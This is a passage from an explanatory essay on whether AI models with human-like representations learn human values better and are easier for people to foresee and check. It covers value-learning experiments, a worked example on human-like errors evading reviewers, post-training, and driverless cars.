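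A correlation across 20 models could arise because better models are both more human-like and better at everything else. Wynn and colleagues partly addressed this by gradually blending each model's similarities with people's, which improved performance for all the models. Using people's similarities alone, the program chose about 18 bad actions in 1,000 when it faced new moral choices, compared with 438 when it used similarities based on the length of each description. Length is a weak baseline, however. People may also have called two actions similar partly because both seemed wrong, in which case their similarity ratings already contained some of the moral judgments that the program had to learn.

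The benefit nearly disappeared in more realistic learners. When nine language models chose the actions themselves, with the earlier scores in the prompt, the correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.1. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action per run, so they had little room to improve. Assistants that already know what people disapprove of may gain little from more human-like representations, at least on choices this easy.

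A more human-like model isn't always better, either. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe earlier work in which models whose representations were very similar to or very different from people's learned better from a few examples than models in between. If the same holds for values, making a model slightly more human-like could make it worse, even if a larger change would make it better.

The values in these experiments were also averages across 20 English-speaking Americans per quality. A system that learns them quickly has become good at matching or predicting an average, including any mistakes in it.

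### Foreseeing mistakes and catching them

Supporters of human-like models also argue that people can understand and predict them more easily. Wynn and colleagues suggest that this makes systems with human-like representations more trustworthy. The argument has some merit, because psychologists have catalogued human errors for decades, so a company whose model makes the same errors knows where to add checks. If a model instead fails on a photograph because of a texture nobody can see, its developers may not learn of the weakness until it causes an accident.

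People may be able to foresee an error in general but still find it hard to catch in a particular case, because the person checking is likely to make it too. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and a human reviewer is wrong on 20%. The reviewer works out each answer separately and investigates any disagreement. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of the questions, and those errors get through. If the model errs only where the reviewer does, all 10% get through. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but when its errors are more human-like, five times as many go undetected.

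This is a strong argument against training for human-like errors in any system that people have to check. It applies less to human-like representations, since a model can group objects and actions as people do and still do arithmetic correctly. The AligNet vision models became more human-like and also more accurate on many other tasks. Training that leaves out the errors may therefore keep some of the benefits, but nobody has shown that it makes a model easier to oversee.

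Post-training makes assistants less like people in many ways, only some of which look like improvements. Users have no reason to want an assistant that loses its temper or gives up on a long calculation. But if the same training makes a model worse at predicting how an angry or discouraged person will act, the model becomes less able to help that person. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that a single model can satisfy every kind of pluralism. A developer could keep one model for simulating people and another for advising them.

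A driverless car has to predict what people will do and choose the correct action itself, and it can't fully separate these two jobs. It should predict that other drivers will speed up at a yellow light without doing so itself. But those drivers are also predicting what the car will do. If it brakes where no person would, because it has correctly calculated that braking is slightly safer, the driver behind may run into it. The correct action then depends partly on what people expect, so the car has to drive somewhat like a person to be safe.
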